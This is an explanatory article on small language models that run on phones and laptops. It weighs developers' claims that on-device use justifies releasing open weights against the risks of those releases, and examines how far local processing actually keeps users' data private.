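# On-device use as a reason for openly releasing small language models

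## What are on-device models and open weights?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most people use one through a website or app that sends their words to a data centre and displays the reply. An on-device model runs on the user's own phone, tablet or computer instead. Since 2023, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other developers have released models small enough to run this way and have let anyone download them. One reason they gave is that local use brings privacy, speed and wider access. People disagree about whether those benefits depend on free download, and about how much they should count against its risks.

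A model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters. To train it, a developer runs it on large amounts of text and adjusts the parameters a little at a time to improve its predictions. The learned values are called weights. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, explained in a 2024 report that the weights determine what output the model gives for any input. Anyone who has them can run the model and change it, for instance by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data.

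Language models handle text in tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary. The software uses those scores to pick the next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Abstreiter, Tarkoma and Morabito (2025), in *Sometimes Painful but Certainly Promising*, describe small language models as typically having fewer than 10 billion parameters, but note that this boundary is not universal. The practical test is whether the model fits in the device's memory.

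### The memory arithmetic

Two numbers give the space that the weights need:

bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits each. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a smaller set of values. Four bits can represent only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion parameters, so its weights take up 7.6 billion bytes at 16 bits and 1.9 billion at 4 bits. Microsoft ran a 4-bit copy offline on an iPhone 14, and the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) gives its size as roughly 1.8 GB. The small difference is probably due to units, since 1.9 billion bytes is 1.77 GB if a gigabyte is counted as 1,073,741,824 bytes rather than 1 billion.

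Llama 3.2, which Meta released in September 2024, allows a closer check. Its model card (the fact sheet that accompanies a release) gives exact parameter counts, 1.23 billion for the 1B model and 3.21 billion for the 3B, and reports Meta's measurements of both on a OnePlus 12, an Android phone. In the table, "MB" means 1,048,576 bytes, the unit that fits Meta's figures. The 4-bit rows are for SpinQuant, one of two quantization methods that Meta used.

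| Model | Bits per weight | Weights, by the formula | File size, measured | Memory in use, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 2.46 billion bytes (2,346 MB) | 2,358 MB | 3,185 MB |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4 | 0.62 billion bytes (587 MB) | 1,083 MB | 1,921 MB |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16 | 6.42 billion bytes (6,123 MB) | 6,129 MB | 7,419 MB |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4 | 1.61 billion bytes (1,531 MB) | 2,435 MB | 3,726 MB |

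At 16 bits, the formula comes within 1% of the actual file size. At 4 bits, it gives a figure well below the actual size because only part of the model is stored at 4 bits. Meta kept 8 bits for the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, and for the final layer, which turns numbers back into token scores. Both layers grow with the vocabulary, so they take up a larger share of a smaller model. Each group of 32 quantized weights also needs its own scale factor. Dividing file size by parameter count gives an average of about 7.4 bits per weight for the 1B model and 6.4 for the 3B.

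Running a model also takes more memory than the size of its file. In Meta's measurements, the difference was about 830 MB for the 1B model and 1,290 MB for the 3B, and quantizing the weights barely changed it. Part of the difference is probably the key-value cache, where the software stores intermediate results for each token of the conversation to avoid recomputing them.

This cache grows with the length of the text. Phi-3-mini has 32 layers, and each layer stores two vectors of 3,072 numbers for every token. At 16 bits per number, that makes 393,216 bytes per token. A conversation that fills the model's default limit of 4,096 tokens needs about 1.6 billion bytes of cache, on top of the 1.8 GB that Microsoft gives for the 4-bit weights. Filling the 128K-token limit of the extended version would take more than 50 billion bytes, unless the software compresses the cache too.

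The average smartphone had 8.4 GB of memory in December 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone Average DRAM Hits Record 8.4GB in 2025* (2026), but the amount varies widely between phones. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) reports that high-end phones now mostly have 12 GB, mid-range phones 8 GB and entry-level phones around 4 GB.

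Cheap laptops have been coming with less memory because memory has become expensive. Apple's MacBook Neo, introduced in 2026, has 8 GB. Freedman reported in *8GB of RAM is back on laptops* (2026) that Dell, Acer and Microsoft are among the companies that have gone from 16 GB back to 8 GB. Asus may do the same with its budget PCs, according to Amir's *Bad news, budget fans* (2026).

On an 8 GB device, Llama 3.2 3B would take about nine-tenths of the memory at 16 bits, leaving little for the operating system and other apps. At 4 bits it would take a little under half. On a 4 GB phone, even the 4-bit version would take about nine-tenths, so only the 1B model looks realistic. A claim that a model fits on a phone is therefore of little use without the parameter count, the number of bits and some idea of which phone.

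### What compression costs

Rounding the weights loses some accuracy, depending on the method. In Meta's tests, the 1B model scored 49.3% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with 16-bit weights and 43.3% after a plain 4-bit quantization that Meta did not release. SpinQuant recovered most of the loss, scoring 47.3%. The model scored 49.0% with QLoRA, Meta's other method, which trains the model further with the rounding in place. The loss was larger for some skills. On one test of using software tools, the 1B model fell from 25.7% to 15.9% with SpinQuant.

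Quantization keeps the number of parameters the same, while pruning reduces it by removing parts of a trained network. Distillation trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The small model learns from the larger model's scores for all possible next tokens, which carry much more information than the single actual next token used as the target in ordinary training.

Meta combined the two methods, according to its release announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024). It pruned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 1B and 3B, then used output scores from the 8B and 70B models as training targets to recover lost performance. The 3B model still scores lower than the 8B model on MMLU, at 63.4% versus 69.4%. Developers can also apply these techniques to much larger models, so today's size limits are not fixed. Smaller weights also tend to speed up generation, since the chip has less to read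 from memory for each token.

### Where a model runs, and who may have its weights

A company that releases a small model for phones has usually decided both where the model runs, on the user's device or on a server, and who may have the weights. Its announcement tends to treat these as one decision. A model has open weights if anyone may download them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses much the same definition. A model has closed weights if the developer keeps them for itself. Some models of each type run on devices, and others run on servers.

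| | Anyone may have the weights | Only the developer may have the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs on the user's device** | Llama 3.2 1B (Meta) | Gemini Nano (Google) |
| **Runs on a server** | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) |

Google builds Gemini Nano into phones without publishing its weights, so a model can run locally and remain closed. The division between device and server is loose for models with open weights because, as NTIA noted, users can run them on a local machine or on computing power bought from a cloud service. Llama 3.1 405B is in the server row only because of its size. Even at 4 bits, its weights would take about 203 billion bytes, some 24 times the memory of an 8 GB laptop.

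Companies also speak of "edge" models, which run on any hardware near the user, such as a phone, a car or an office server.

Developers can also choose options between closed and open weights, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers or releasing a model in stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese developer Z.AI first had security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access through its own service, and finally released the weights. The paper also stresses that a developer can open closed weights at any time but cannot close them again once people have copies.

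Meta claimed that running models locally makes responses quick and keeps messages on the phone. These advantages come from on-device use, the table's top row. The risk that someone will remove a model's safety training and share the altered copy comes from open weights, the left-hand column. Anyone who argues that the advantages justify the risk must also show that they would be unavailable, or at least smaller, if the weights stayed closed.

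### Open weights and open source

People often call any downloadable model "open source", but Google avoided the term when it released the first Gemma models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, in February 2024. In Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024), Anne Bertucio and Helen King wrote that "open models" offer "free access to the model weights", while the rules on use, redistribution and ownership of variants differ from model to model and may not come from an open-source licence. The established definition of open source also sets requirements for redistribution and derived works, and it rules out discrimination. Gemma's terms at that date let people use the models commercially, share them and publish modified versions, but developers had to agree to avoid harmful uses, a condition that standard open-source licences don't contain.

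Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 goes further by requiring any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the release date to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Anyone who redistributes the model must display "Built with Llama". The licence also forbids a long list of uses, including removing the model's safety measures. Anyone with the weights still has the technical means to remove them, and NTIA observed that such use restrictions can be hard to enforce.

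Besides their licences, models differ in what is released with the weights. Tse and colleagues point out that most models described as open source come without their training data or the software used to produce them. A user can run and modify such a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it. This hardly matters to someone who just wants a chatbot that works on a plane, since the weights and some compatible software are enough for that.

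### Marginal risk and server-side safeguards

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Suppose a small model can write a convincing scam email. If earlier models write equally good ones, the new model can still do harm, but the marginal risk of releasing it is close to zero. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for assessing the marginal risk of misuse. It found that research at the time could not establish the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons.

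NTIA adopted the idea and attached three conditions. The risk must be greater with widely available weights than with closed ones. It must exceed the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the class the agency was studying. And it must come from future releases, beyond what existing open models make possible. The agency was studying "dual-use foundation models", a legal category of powerful general-purpose systems, and gave a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters as an example of one outside the category. Under the second condition, almost every model that fits on a phone was therefore part of the baseline against which NTIA measured risk.

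One weakness of assessing marginal risk is that each release raises the baseline for the next. NTIA itself warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another. Tse and colleagues add that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can compound over successive releases. They also find that most evaluations still don't systematically compare new models with existing tools, so many claims of low marginal risk lack supporting measurements.

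A provider that runs a model on its own machines can filter prompts and answers, monitor use, ban accounts, and update or withdraw the model. These server-side safeguards, which no licence can supply, are available only while the provider runs the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists similar controls and notes that the developer loses all of them for each downloaded copy. Developers can publish filters alongside the weights, but users can easily switch them off, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse some requests, is part of the weights, so every copy includes it until someone removes it by fine-tuning.

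Keeping the weights closed does not preserve all of these safeguards either. When a closed model runs entirely on a phone, the prompts never reach the provider's servers, so the provider cannot filter or monitor them there.

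## What benefits did the companies claim?

The companies' case for small open models changed between 2024 and 2026. When Google released the first Gemma models, it argued mostly from the general advantages of openness and mentioned laptops and phones only as places to run them. In September 2024 Meta gave privacy and speed as reasons to run a model locally, and Google did the same in 2025. By 2026 both companies were promoting local models for agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps using a person's files and apps.

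### 2024: from openness to the phone

Small open models came before the on-device argument. The French company Mistral AI released Mistral 7B in September 2023, with a focus on strong performance for its size, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, the model's 7 billion parameters take up about 3.5 GB, so many laptops could hold it.

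Google followed on 21 February 2024 with two Gemma models. In the technical report, *Gemma* (2024), Google DeepMind's Gemma Team described the 2B model as "for CPU and on-device applications", meaning it can run on an ordinary processor, and the 7B model as for more powerful chips. The parameter counts in the report add up to 2.51 billion and 8.54 billion, more than the names suggest, so the 2B model's weights take up about 5 GB at 16 bits per parameter.

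The Gemma Team argued that open release drives science and innovation, that developers could fine-tune the models for their own purposes, and that safety researchers would have more models to study. The team also argued that broad access should "reduce the economic and technical barriers" for new companies and independent developers. These benefits would apply equally to a model too big for any laptop, and the team's discussion of them mentions neither user privacy nor speed. Google's launch post, *Gemma*, comes a little closer to citing on-device use as a benefit. In it, Google wrote that the models run on laptops, desktops, phones and other connected devices, "enabling broadly accessible AI capabilities".

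Another benefit of running your own copy of a model is that you can normally ignore updates that would break prompts you have carefully tested. Gemma's terms of use, however, told users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. Willison (2024), in *Gemma*, disliked this clause because it conflicted with that benefit, though he later found that similar clauses were not uncommon.

Microsoft's April 2024 *Phi-3 Technical Report*, subtitled "A Highly Capable Language Model Locally on Your Phone", mainly claims that Phi-3-mini is highly capable for its size. The model scored 68.8% on the MMLU exam questions, close to the 71.4% of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model available only through a server. It did much worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, scoring 64.0% against GPT-3.5's 85.8%. Microsoft chose this trade-off, filtering out training text such as the result of a particular football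 match to leave more of the small model's capacity for reasoning. The offline iPhone test served mainly to show that a capable model could fit on a phone.

In its launch posts, Microsoft recommended small models for devices with little computing power or no connection, tasks that need quick answers, and customers watching their costs. It mentioned organisations that want to keep data on their own premises. It also gave the example of a farmer who photographs a diseased leaf and gets advice on the spot. Microsoft released Phi-3-mini under the MIT licence, which sets almost no conditions.

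Apple released OpenELM in the same week, in four sizes from 270 million to 3 billion parameters. The models were small enough for phones, and Apple supplied code to convert them for its own devices, but the reason it gave in its paper was reproducible research. Apple published the training code, logs and intermediate versions along with the weights, so that other researchers could check how it had built the models. Two months later, Apple announced AI features for the iPhone, with on-device privacy as a main selling point, but it used a different model for them and did not release the weights.

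MiniCPM is a family of small models from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, both in China. In their 2024 paper on MiniCPM-V, its developers argued that dependence on cloud servers kept models that handle images out of mobile, offline, energy-sensitive and privacy-sensitive uses. They meant their 8-billion-parameter model to make those uses possible on a phone.

Meta stated the argument most plainly on 25 September 2024, when it released Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. It wrote that running the models locally has "two major advantages": prompts and responses "can feel instantaneous" because the device does the processing, and the application keeps information private "by not sending data such as messages and calendar information to the cloud". Meta's example was an app that summarises a person's last ten messages, picks out tasks and sends calendar invitations for follow-up meetings.

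Two details limit Meta's claims about privacy and speed. Meta expected some apps to handle some requests on the device and send others to a larger model in the cloud, so privacy would depend on which requests the developer had the app send. The speed demonstration in the announcement used a quantized model that Meta had not yet released. Only the larger 16-bit weights were available for download that day, and the quantized versions followed a month later.

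In the same announcement, Meta separately argued that openness gives more people access to the opportunities of AI, guards against a few companies holding too much power, and spreads the technology more equitably and safely. It also said that developers without the computing power for Llama 3.1 405B had asked for something they could use, which is the only one of these points that links openness to small size.

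In October 2024 Mistral AI made much the same privacy and offline arguments for Ministral 3B and 8B, which it aimed at on-device translation, offline assistants, local data analysis and robots. It published the 8B weights for research use only. It did not publish the weights of the 3B model, which was better suited to phones, and instead offered that model through its servers and by commercial agreement. Mistral reversed this in December 2025, when it released new Ministral models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use.

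### 2025: privacy moves into the headlines

OpenAI had not released the weights of a large language model since GPT-2 in 2019. In February 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked followers on X whether it would be more useful to openly release a fairly small model at the level of o3-mini, OpenAI's compact reasoning model of the time, that would still need a GPU, or the best phone-sized model the company could make. The o3-mini option won with about 54% of roughly 128,000 votes. A poll of one person's followers is weak evidence of what the public wants, but this one shows that OpenAI was treating a phone model and a more capable local model as alternatives.

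OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, along with a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for data-centre chips. It compared gpt-oss-20b to o3-mini and recommended it for on-device use and for quick experiments without costly infrastructure. It also said that open models lower barriers for emerging markets and for smaller organisations that cannot afford closed ones. The model has 21 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion of them for each token, a design called mixture of experts. This saves computation, but the device still has to store all the parameters, so OpenAI listed 16 GB of memory as the requirement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also wrote that people could run the smaller model on a phone, though few phones had that much memory.

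Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, in sizes of 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. In *Introducing Gemma 3*, Farabet and Warkentin (2025) wrote that the models would "run fast, directly on devices", which covered a wide range of hardware from phones to workstations, and would help developers create applications wherever people need them. They did not mention user privacy. Their headline claim was that Gemma 3 was the most capable model that fits on a single GPU or TPU (Google's own AI chip), and they illustrated it with a count of NVIDIA H100s, which are data-centre chips.

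Two months later, in *Announcing Gemma 3n preview*, Google's Gonzalez and Shivanna (2025) listed "Privacy-First & Offline Ready" among the model's main features. They explained that running locally allows features that "respect user privacy and function reliably, even without an internet connection". They also promised that Gemma 3n would start responding about 1.5 times faster on a phone than Gemma 3 4B. Because Gemma 3 4B is also a local model, the figure doesn't show whether a phone responds sooner than a server.

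Gemma 3n also made parameter counts harder to interpret. Its two versions have about 5 and 8 billion parameters, but Gonzalez and Shivanna said they use 2 GB and 3 GB of memory, comparable to models with 2 and 4 billion. The memory saving comes from "per-layer embeddings", extra tables where each layer of the network looks up values for a token. The software needs only a few rows of these tables at a time, so it can keep the rest outside the fastest memory. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) lists the smaller version as having 5.44 billion parameters in total and 1.91 billion "effective" ones.

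In August 2025 Google released a much smaller model, Gemma 3 270M, which *Introducing Gemma 3 270M* (Lacombe and Kenealy, 2025) described as a highly specialised tool. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that 170 million of its 270 million parameters are in the embedding layer. Google intended developers to fine-tune it in minutes for one narrow job and then run it on cheap hardware. It did not intend the model for complex conversation. ETCentric's *Google Says New Gemma 3 Is Ideal for Mobile, Edge Devices* (2025) emphasised low power use and operation without a connection. In Google's own test on a Pixel 9 Pro phone, 25 conversations used 0.75% of the battery.

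Microsoft continued the Phi line with Phi-4-mini, again with 3.8 billion parameters, and the 5.6-billion-parameter Phi-4-multimodal, which also accepts images and sound. It made its most direct privacy claim for Fara-7B, a model released in November 2025 that operates a computer by processing screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Microsoft argued that running Fara-7B on the user's own machine reduces delay and keeps the user's data local. Keeping data local matters more for this model than for a chatbot, because screenshots can show anything the user has open. Microsoft built Fara-7B by further training an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family.

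### 2026: agents on the laptop

Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026. Its launch post, *Gemma 4*, promised that the two smallest models, E2B and E4B, would "run completely offline with near-zero latency" on phones and small computers such as the Raspberry Pi, while saving memory and battery. It gave no latency figure. For larger computers, Google offered models of 26 and 31 billion parameters as offline coding assistants. A companion post, *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4*, promoted agents that plan and act on the device.

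Gemma 4 was also the first Gemma family released under Apache 2.0, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing*. Google presented the licence as a benefit in itself, saying it brings "digital sovereignty" and "complete control over your data, infrastructure, and models". This overstates what a licence can do. It lets people run the model wherever they like, but their data stays with them only if they run it on their own machine. An app maker can use the same licence to run Gemma 4 on a server and log every prompt.

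The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, gives memory figures that readers can use to check which devices the models suit. E2B's weights take 4.6 GB at 16 bits and 0.8 GB in a compressed version for phones, which mixes 2-bit and 4-bit weights. The 16-bit figure matches two bytes for each of 2.3 billion parameters, so it appears to leave out the per-layer tables, which hold another 2.34 billion. E2B needs little fast memory, but a phone still has to store those tables.

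Models of a given size had also become more capable. According to the Gemma Team, E2B roughly matches the previous year's Gemma 3 27B with about a tenth of the parameters. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, E2B scored 43.4% and Gemma 3 27B scored 42.4%. The older model did better on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, scoring 67.6% to E2B's 60.0%.

A 12-billion-parameter version followed in June 2026. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* calls it "Laptop ready" and says 16 GB of memory is enough. That is true only after quantization, since the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* puts the weights at 24 GB uncompressed and 7.65 GB at about 4 bits. The launch post focuses on capability. Google discussed privacy in a companion piece, *Bringing Gemma 4 12B to your laptop*, which says "your data stays on your device" and also claims responsiveness and cost efficiency. The same piece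 announced a dictation app for the Mac that runs entirely on the device.

In 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family included small models with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters and supported 201 languages and dialects, according to *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026). Google also advertises language coverage as a form of access, and says Gemma 4 supports more than 140 languages.

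Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model for agents that run locally. It has about 30 billion parameters, nine times as many as Llama 3.2 3B, and Meta trained it by distillation from Muse Spark, a stronger model whose weights were then closed. In the announcement, whose text appears in *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026), Meta first said that local use lets people use AI anywhere, "with or without an Internet connection". It then pointed out that an agent that manages someone's schedule, messages and files needs "deep access to personal context", which implies a reason to prefer a local agent but doesn't quite promise privacy. *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), from Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, more directly recommends local deployment "for privacy, reducing costs, or just hacking around".

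Few people own a computer that can run Muse Glimmer comfortably. Meta's model card, *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, lists a 16.8 GB compressed version for machines with 24 GB of graphics memory and a 19.7 GB version for machines with 32 GB. Meta's "consumer hardware" therefore means an expensive gaming PC or a high-end Mac, whereas its small models in 2024 were for phones. Meta reported that compression lowered the average score on 15 benchmarks by 1.0% for the smaller version and 0.2% for the larger one.

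### The claims side by side

The table lists the benefits that each developer attached to the release. "Gemma terms" are Google's own conditions of use.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Target device | Licence | Main benefits named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B (Google) | February 2024 | 2.5 billion | Laptops, phones | Gemma terms | Research, innovation, lower barriers for developers |
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | April 2024 | 3.8 billion | Phones | MIT | Offline use, speed, cost, data kept in-house |
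| OpenELM (Apple) | April 2024 | 0.27 to 3 billion | Apple devices | Apple's own | Reproducible research |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B (Meta) | September 2024 | 1.23 and 3.21 billion | Phones | Llama 3.2 licence | Speed, privacy; separately, wider access and less concentrated power |
| Ministral 3B and 8B (Mistral AI) | October 2024 | 3 and 8 billion | Phones, laptops, robots | Research licence for 8B; 3B weights closed | Privacy, offline use, speed |
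| Gemma 3 (Google) | March 2025 | 1 to 27 billion | Phones to workstations | Gemma terms | Speed, choice of hardware |
| Gemma 3n (Google) | May 2025 | 5 and 8 billion | Phones, tablets, laptops | Gemma terms | Privacy, offline use, speed |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 21 billion | Computers with 16 GB | Apache 2.0 | Cost, customisation, wider access |
| Gemma 3 270M (Google) | August 2025 | 0.27 billion | Phones, low-power devices | Gemma terms | Battery life, offline use, quick fine-tuning |
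| Fara-7B (Microsoft) | November 2025 | 7 billion | Windows PCs | MIT | Privacy, speed |
| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B (Google) | April 2026 | 5 and 8 billion | Phones, Raspberry Pi | Apache 2.0 | Offline use, speed, battery life, control |
| Gemma 4 12B (Google) | June 2026 | 12 billion | Laptops with 16 GB | Apache 2.0 | Privacy, responsiveness, cost |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | August 2026 | 30 billion | Computers with 24 GB or more of graphics memory | Apache 2.0 | Offline use, speed |

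The companies most often cite privacy, speed and offline use. All three come from running the model on the device, so a closed model that runs there could offer them too. Lower cost also comes from running locally, since a user who supplies the processor and electricity doesn't have to pay a provider for each request. Google also advertises low power use, but this only reduces a drawback of running locally, which is that it drains the user's own battery.

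Other benefits would come with any open model, even one that can only run on servers. Researchers can study its weights, companies can adapt it without asking permission, and nobody can withdraw or change the copies they already have. Meta's point about concentrated power also applies to any open model, and if anything more strongly to large ones, where fewer companies can compete.

Small size and open weights complement each other most in fine-tuning. Anyone may adapt an open model, but adapting a very large one takes equipment that most developers don't have. Hugging Face estimated that fully fine-tuning Muse Glimmer takes eight H100 chips with 80 GB of memory each, while a developer can fine-tune Gemma 3 270M in minutes. Google made a related argument for Gemma 4, citing BgGPT, a Bulgarian-language model that the research institute INSAIT had built on Gemma.

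"Access" is the least precise of the claimed benefits. Google used the word in 2024 for models that run on many types of device. OpenAI meant affordability, and Microsoft gave the example of a farmer without a good internet connection. Language coverage is another sense, but it depends on the training data, so a closed model can offer it too. A release can widen access in one sense but not another. Muse Glimmer, for example, is free to download and works offline, but it needs an expensive computer.

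### What the companies stood to gain

Local models suited the companies' other businesses, as their announcements often make plain. Google has the clearest interest because it also runs Android. In *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, Chou and Chang (2026) told app developers that the Gemma 4 models are the foundation for the next Gemini Nano, the closed model inside Android phones. They added that code written for Gemma 4 would work automatically on phones with Gemini Nano 4. An open release thus gives Google apps that are ready for its own product. Gemma 3n had the same role a year earlier, since it shared its architecture with the next generation of Gemini Nano, which Google planned to release later in 2025.

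Google also sells cloud computing, the alternative to running models locally. When it launched the first Gemma models, it offered new Google Cloud customers $300 in credits. In the Gemma 4 post, Google called running models locally "ideal for offline use" and then told developers that "Google Cloud removes all compute ceilings". Hugging Face has a similar mix of interests. Its post recommending Muse Glimmer for the privacy of local use also explains how to rent a Hugging Face server to run it.

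Competition played a part in the timing. *Google unveils new family of open-source AI models called Gemma* (Kahn, 2024) described the first Gemma as a challenge to Meta and to start-ups such as Mistral. *Google announces its answer to DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) connected Gemma 3 with the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose open models had drawn worldwide attention that January. Meta's return in 2026 also had a political side. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg published an essay the same day criticising US restrictions that, he argued, help foreign labs. Meta also promised to open the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (Ars Technica, 2026). This suggests that running on a laptop was only part of Meta's reason for opening its models.

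Chip makers helped with several releases. For Llama 3.2, Meta worked with Qualcomm and MediaTek, which it called the top two makers of mobile processors, and with Arm, whose designs it said are the basis for 99% of mobile devices. Google named Qualcomm, MediaTek and Samsung's chip division as partners for Gemma 3n. These companies gain if buyers start choosing phones by how well they run AI. NVIDIA published instructions for running Muse Glimmer on its own products, from small edge computers to the DGX Spark desktop, and offered a ready-made package for any system with its GPUs.

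AI data centres have pushed up the price of memory, and Google accounts for a large part of that demand, as Ars Technica's *Google's new Gemma 4 12B model* (2026) pointed out. Google has thus helped to raise the price of the 16 GB laptops its model is meant to run on, which works against the promise of wide access.

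## Does local processing keep data private?

When Meta released Llama 3.2, it wrote that developers could build apps "with strong privacy where data never leaves the device". This claim covers whole apps, but running a model locally determines only where the model does its computing. Although this keeps prompts away from the model's provider, other parts of an app can still send the same data elsewhere, and some features must do so to be useful.

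### What local processing prevents

An ordinary cloud provider receives each prompt in a form it can read. It may store the prompt or train a later model on it, its employees may see it, and a court may order the company to hand it over. Privacy policies limit some of this, but users have to trust the company to follow them. A provider that never receives the prompt can't do any of these things. (It can't watch for misuse either.)

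Local processing also avoids sending prompts and replies over a network, where others can monitor the traffic. Encryption hides the words of a prompt on its way to the cloud, but *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports that researchers have inferred the topics of replies from encrypted traffic. An internet provider, for example, could do this. *lm-Meter* (2025), a paper on measuring the speed of on-device models, argues that local models eliminate the exposure of sensitive data on public networks and in remote data centres. This is true as long as the data goes only to the local model.

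Measurements support this narrower claim. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) monitored 205 sessions of Ollama, a program for running open models on a computer, and saw no attempts to connect to the outside. They also saw no prompts leave LM Studio, a similar program with a chat window. They tested only these two desktop programs, each in one configuration. Anyone can do a rough version of the test by turning off the network and checking that the model still answers, but this check would miss an app that saves prompts and uploads them later.

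### Following one request

Meta's example app summarises ten messages and sends calendar invitations. The table shows where data could leave the device as the app handles one request.

| Step | What could leave | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| The app reads the messages | Copies of them, for instance in analytics or crash reports | The app's maker and its suppliers |
| A model writes the summary | Nothing if the model is local, the whole prompt if the app uses a cloud model | The cloud model's provider |
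| The app logs the exchange | The log, if the app uploads it or the user attaches it to a bug report | The app's maker |
| The agent sends the invitation | Its title, description and guest list | The calendar service and every guest |
| The device makes a backup | Messages, summaries and logs | The backup service |

A local model prevents only one of these, the transfer to a cloud model's provider, and only if the app doesn't also use a cloud model. It doesn't stop a dishonest app from uploading the messages once the user lets it read them.

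The calendar invitation is the clearest exception to the claim that data never leaves the device, because it has to reach other people and usually passes through a calendar company's servers. If one of the ten messages mentioned a colleague's illness and the model included that in the invitation's description, every guest could read it.

It is harder for users to see when an app hands a request to a larger cloud model, as Meta expected some apps to do. With this hybrid routing, the small model handles easy requests and sends hard ones to the cloud. The hard requests may well be the more sensitive ones. For example, a 3-billion-parameter model is more likely to handle a long email argument about a divorce badly than a reminder to buy milk.

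The same model can run on a user's own computer or on a rented server. Hugging Face's post on Muse Glimmer gives the settings for connecting OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, to a copy of the model on a rented server. Switching between the two mostly means changing an address in a settings file. Users therefore can't tell where their messages go just from knowing that an assistant uses Muse Glimmer.

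Users could judge hybrid apps better if the apps told them when data was about to leave the device. In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, Chung and Badhe (2026) looked for evidence of such notices in the public documentation of Apple's interface for its on-device models, Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Android's interface for Gemini Nano, and Microsoft Recall, a Windows feature that saves searchable snapshots of the screen. For all four, the documentation left it unclear whether the product met its duties to tell users about tool use or outside connections. Chung and Badhe, who both work for Google, didn't test any devices, so the products may do better than their documentation suggests.

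A feature can run locally and still have connections outside the device. Microsoft states that Recall doesn't use the cloud to store or analyse snapshots, but Chung and Badhe list several related functions with their own data paths, including requests for web metadata, screenshots that users send as feedback, and diagnostics. They argue that a privacy assessment has to cover all of these, because a finding about one component doesn't apply to the whole product.

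### What stays on the device

Keeping data on the device makes the device more valuable to a thief or an investigator. Ibrahim and colleagues found that LM Studio, with the default settings they tested, wrote prompts to an unencrypted log that they could still read days later. Changing one setting and restarting the program stopped the logging. They found no saved prompts from Ollama in the files they searched.

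In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) approached the same software as a police investigator might. He examined Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, the engine the other two rely on, and recovered readable prompt histories and detailed records of model use, assuming the owner had not encrypted the whole disk. Modern phones encrypt their storage by default, so data is harder to recover from a locked phone than from an unencrypted laptop, but encryption gives little protection if a thief takes the phone while it is unlocked.

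Prompts can also remain in a computer's working memory. Ibrahim and colleagues had twelve users take turns on one running server, then recovered text from eleven of them. Clearing some of the memory after each request removed about 69% of the leftover text, but they still recovered some from eleven users. On a personal laptop, this matters mainly if malicious software is already running. It is a bigger concern on a shared office server, which companies also market as "edge" hardware.

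Some people also open their local models to the internet, perhaps by accident. On 4 July 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 Ollama installations that anyone online could reach. The count doesn't show that any of them exposed prompts, but running a model locally isn't enough to ensure privacy if strangers can connect to it.

For some users, the people nearby are a greater threat than a distant company. Chung and Badhe mention abuse survivors who share a device, employees whose company manages their computer, and journalists, doctors and lawyers who may be forced to open their files. A searchable history on a phone could be worse for an abuse survivor than one in a cloud account, if their partner knows the phone's passcode but not the account's password.

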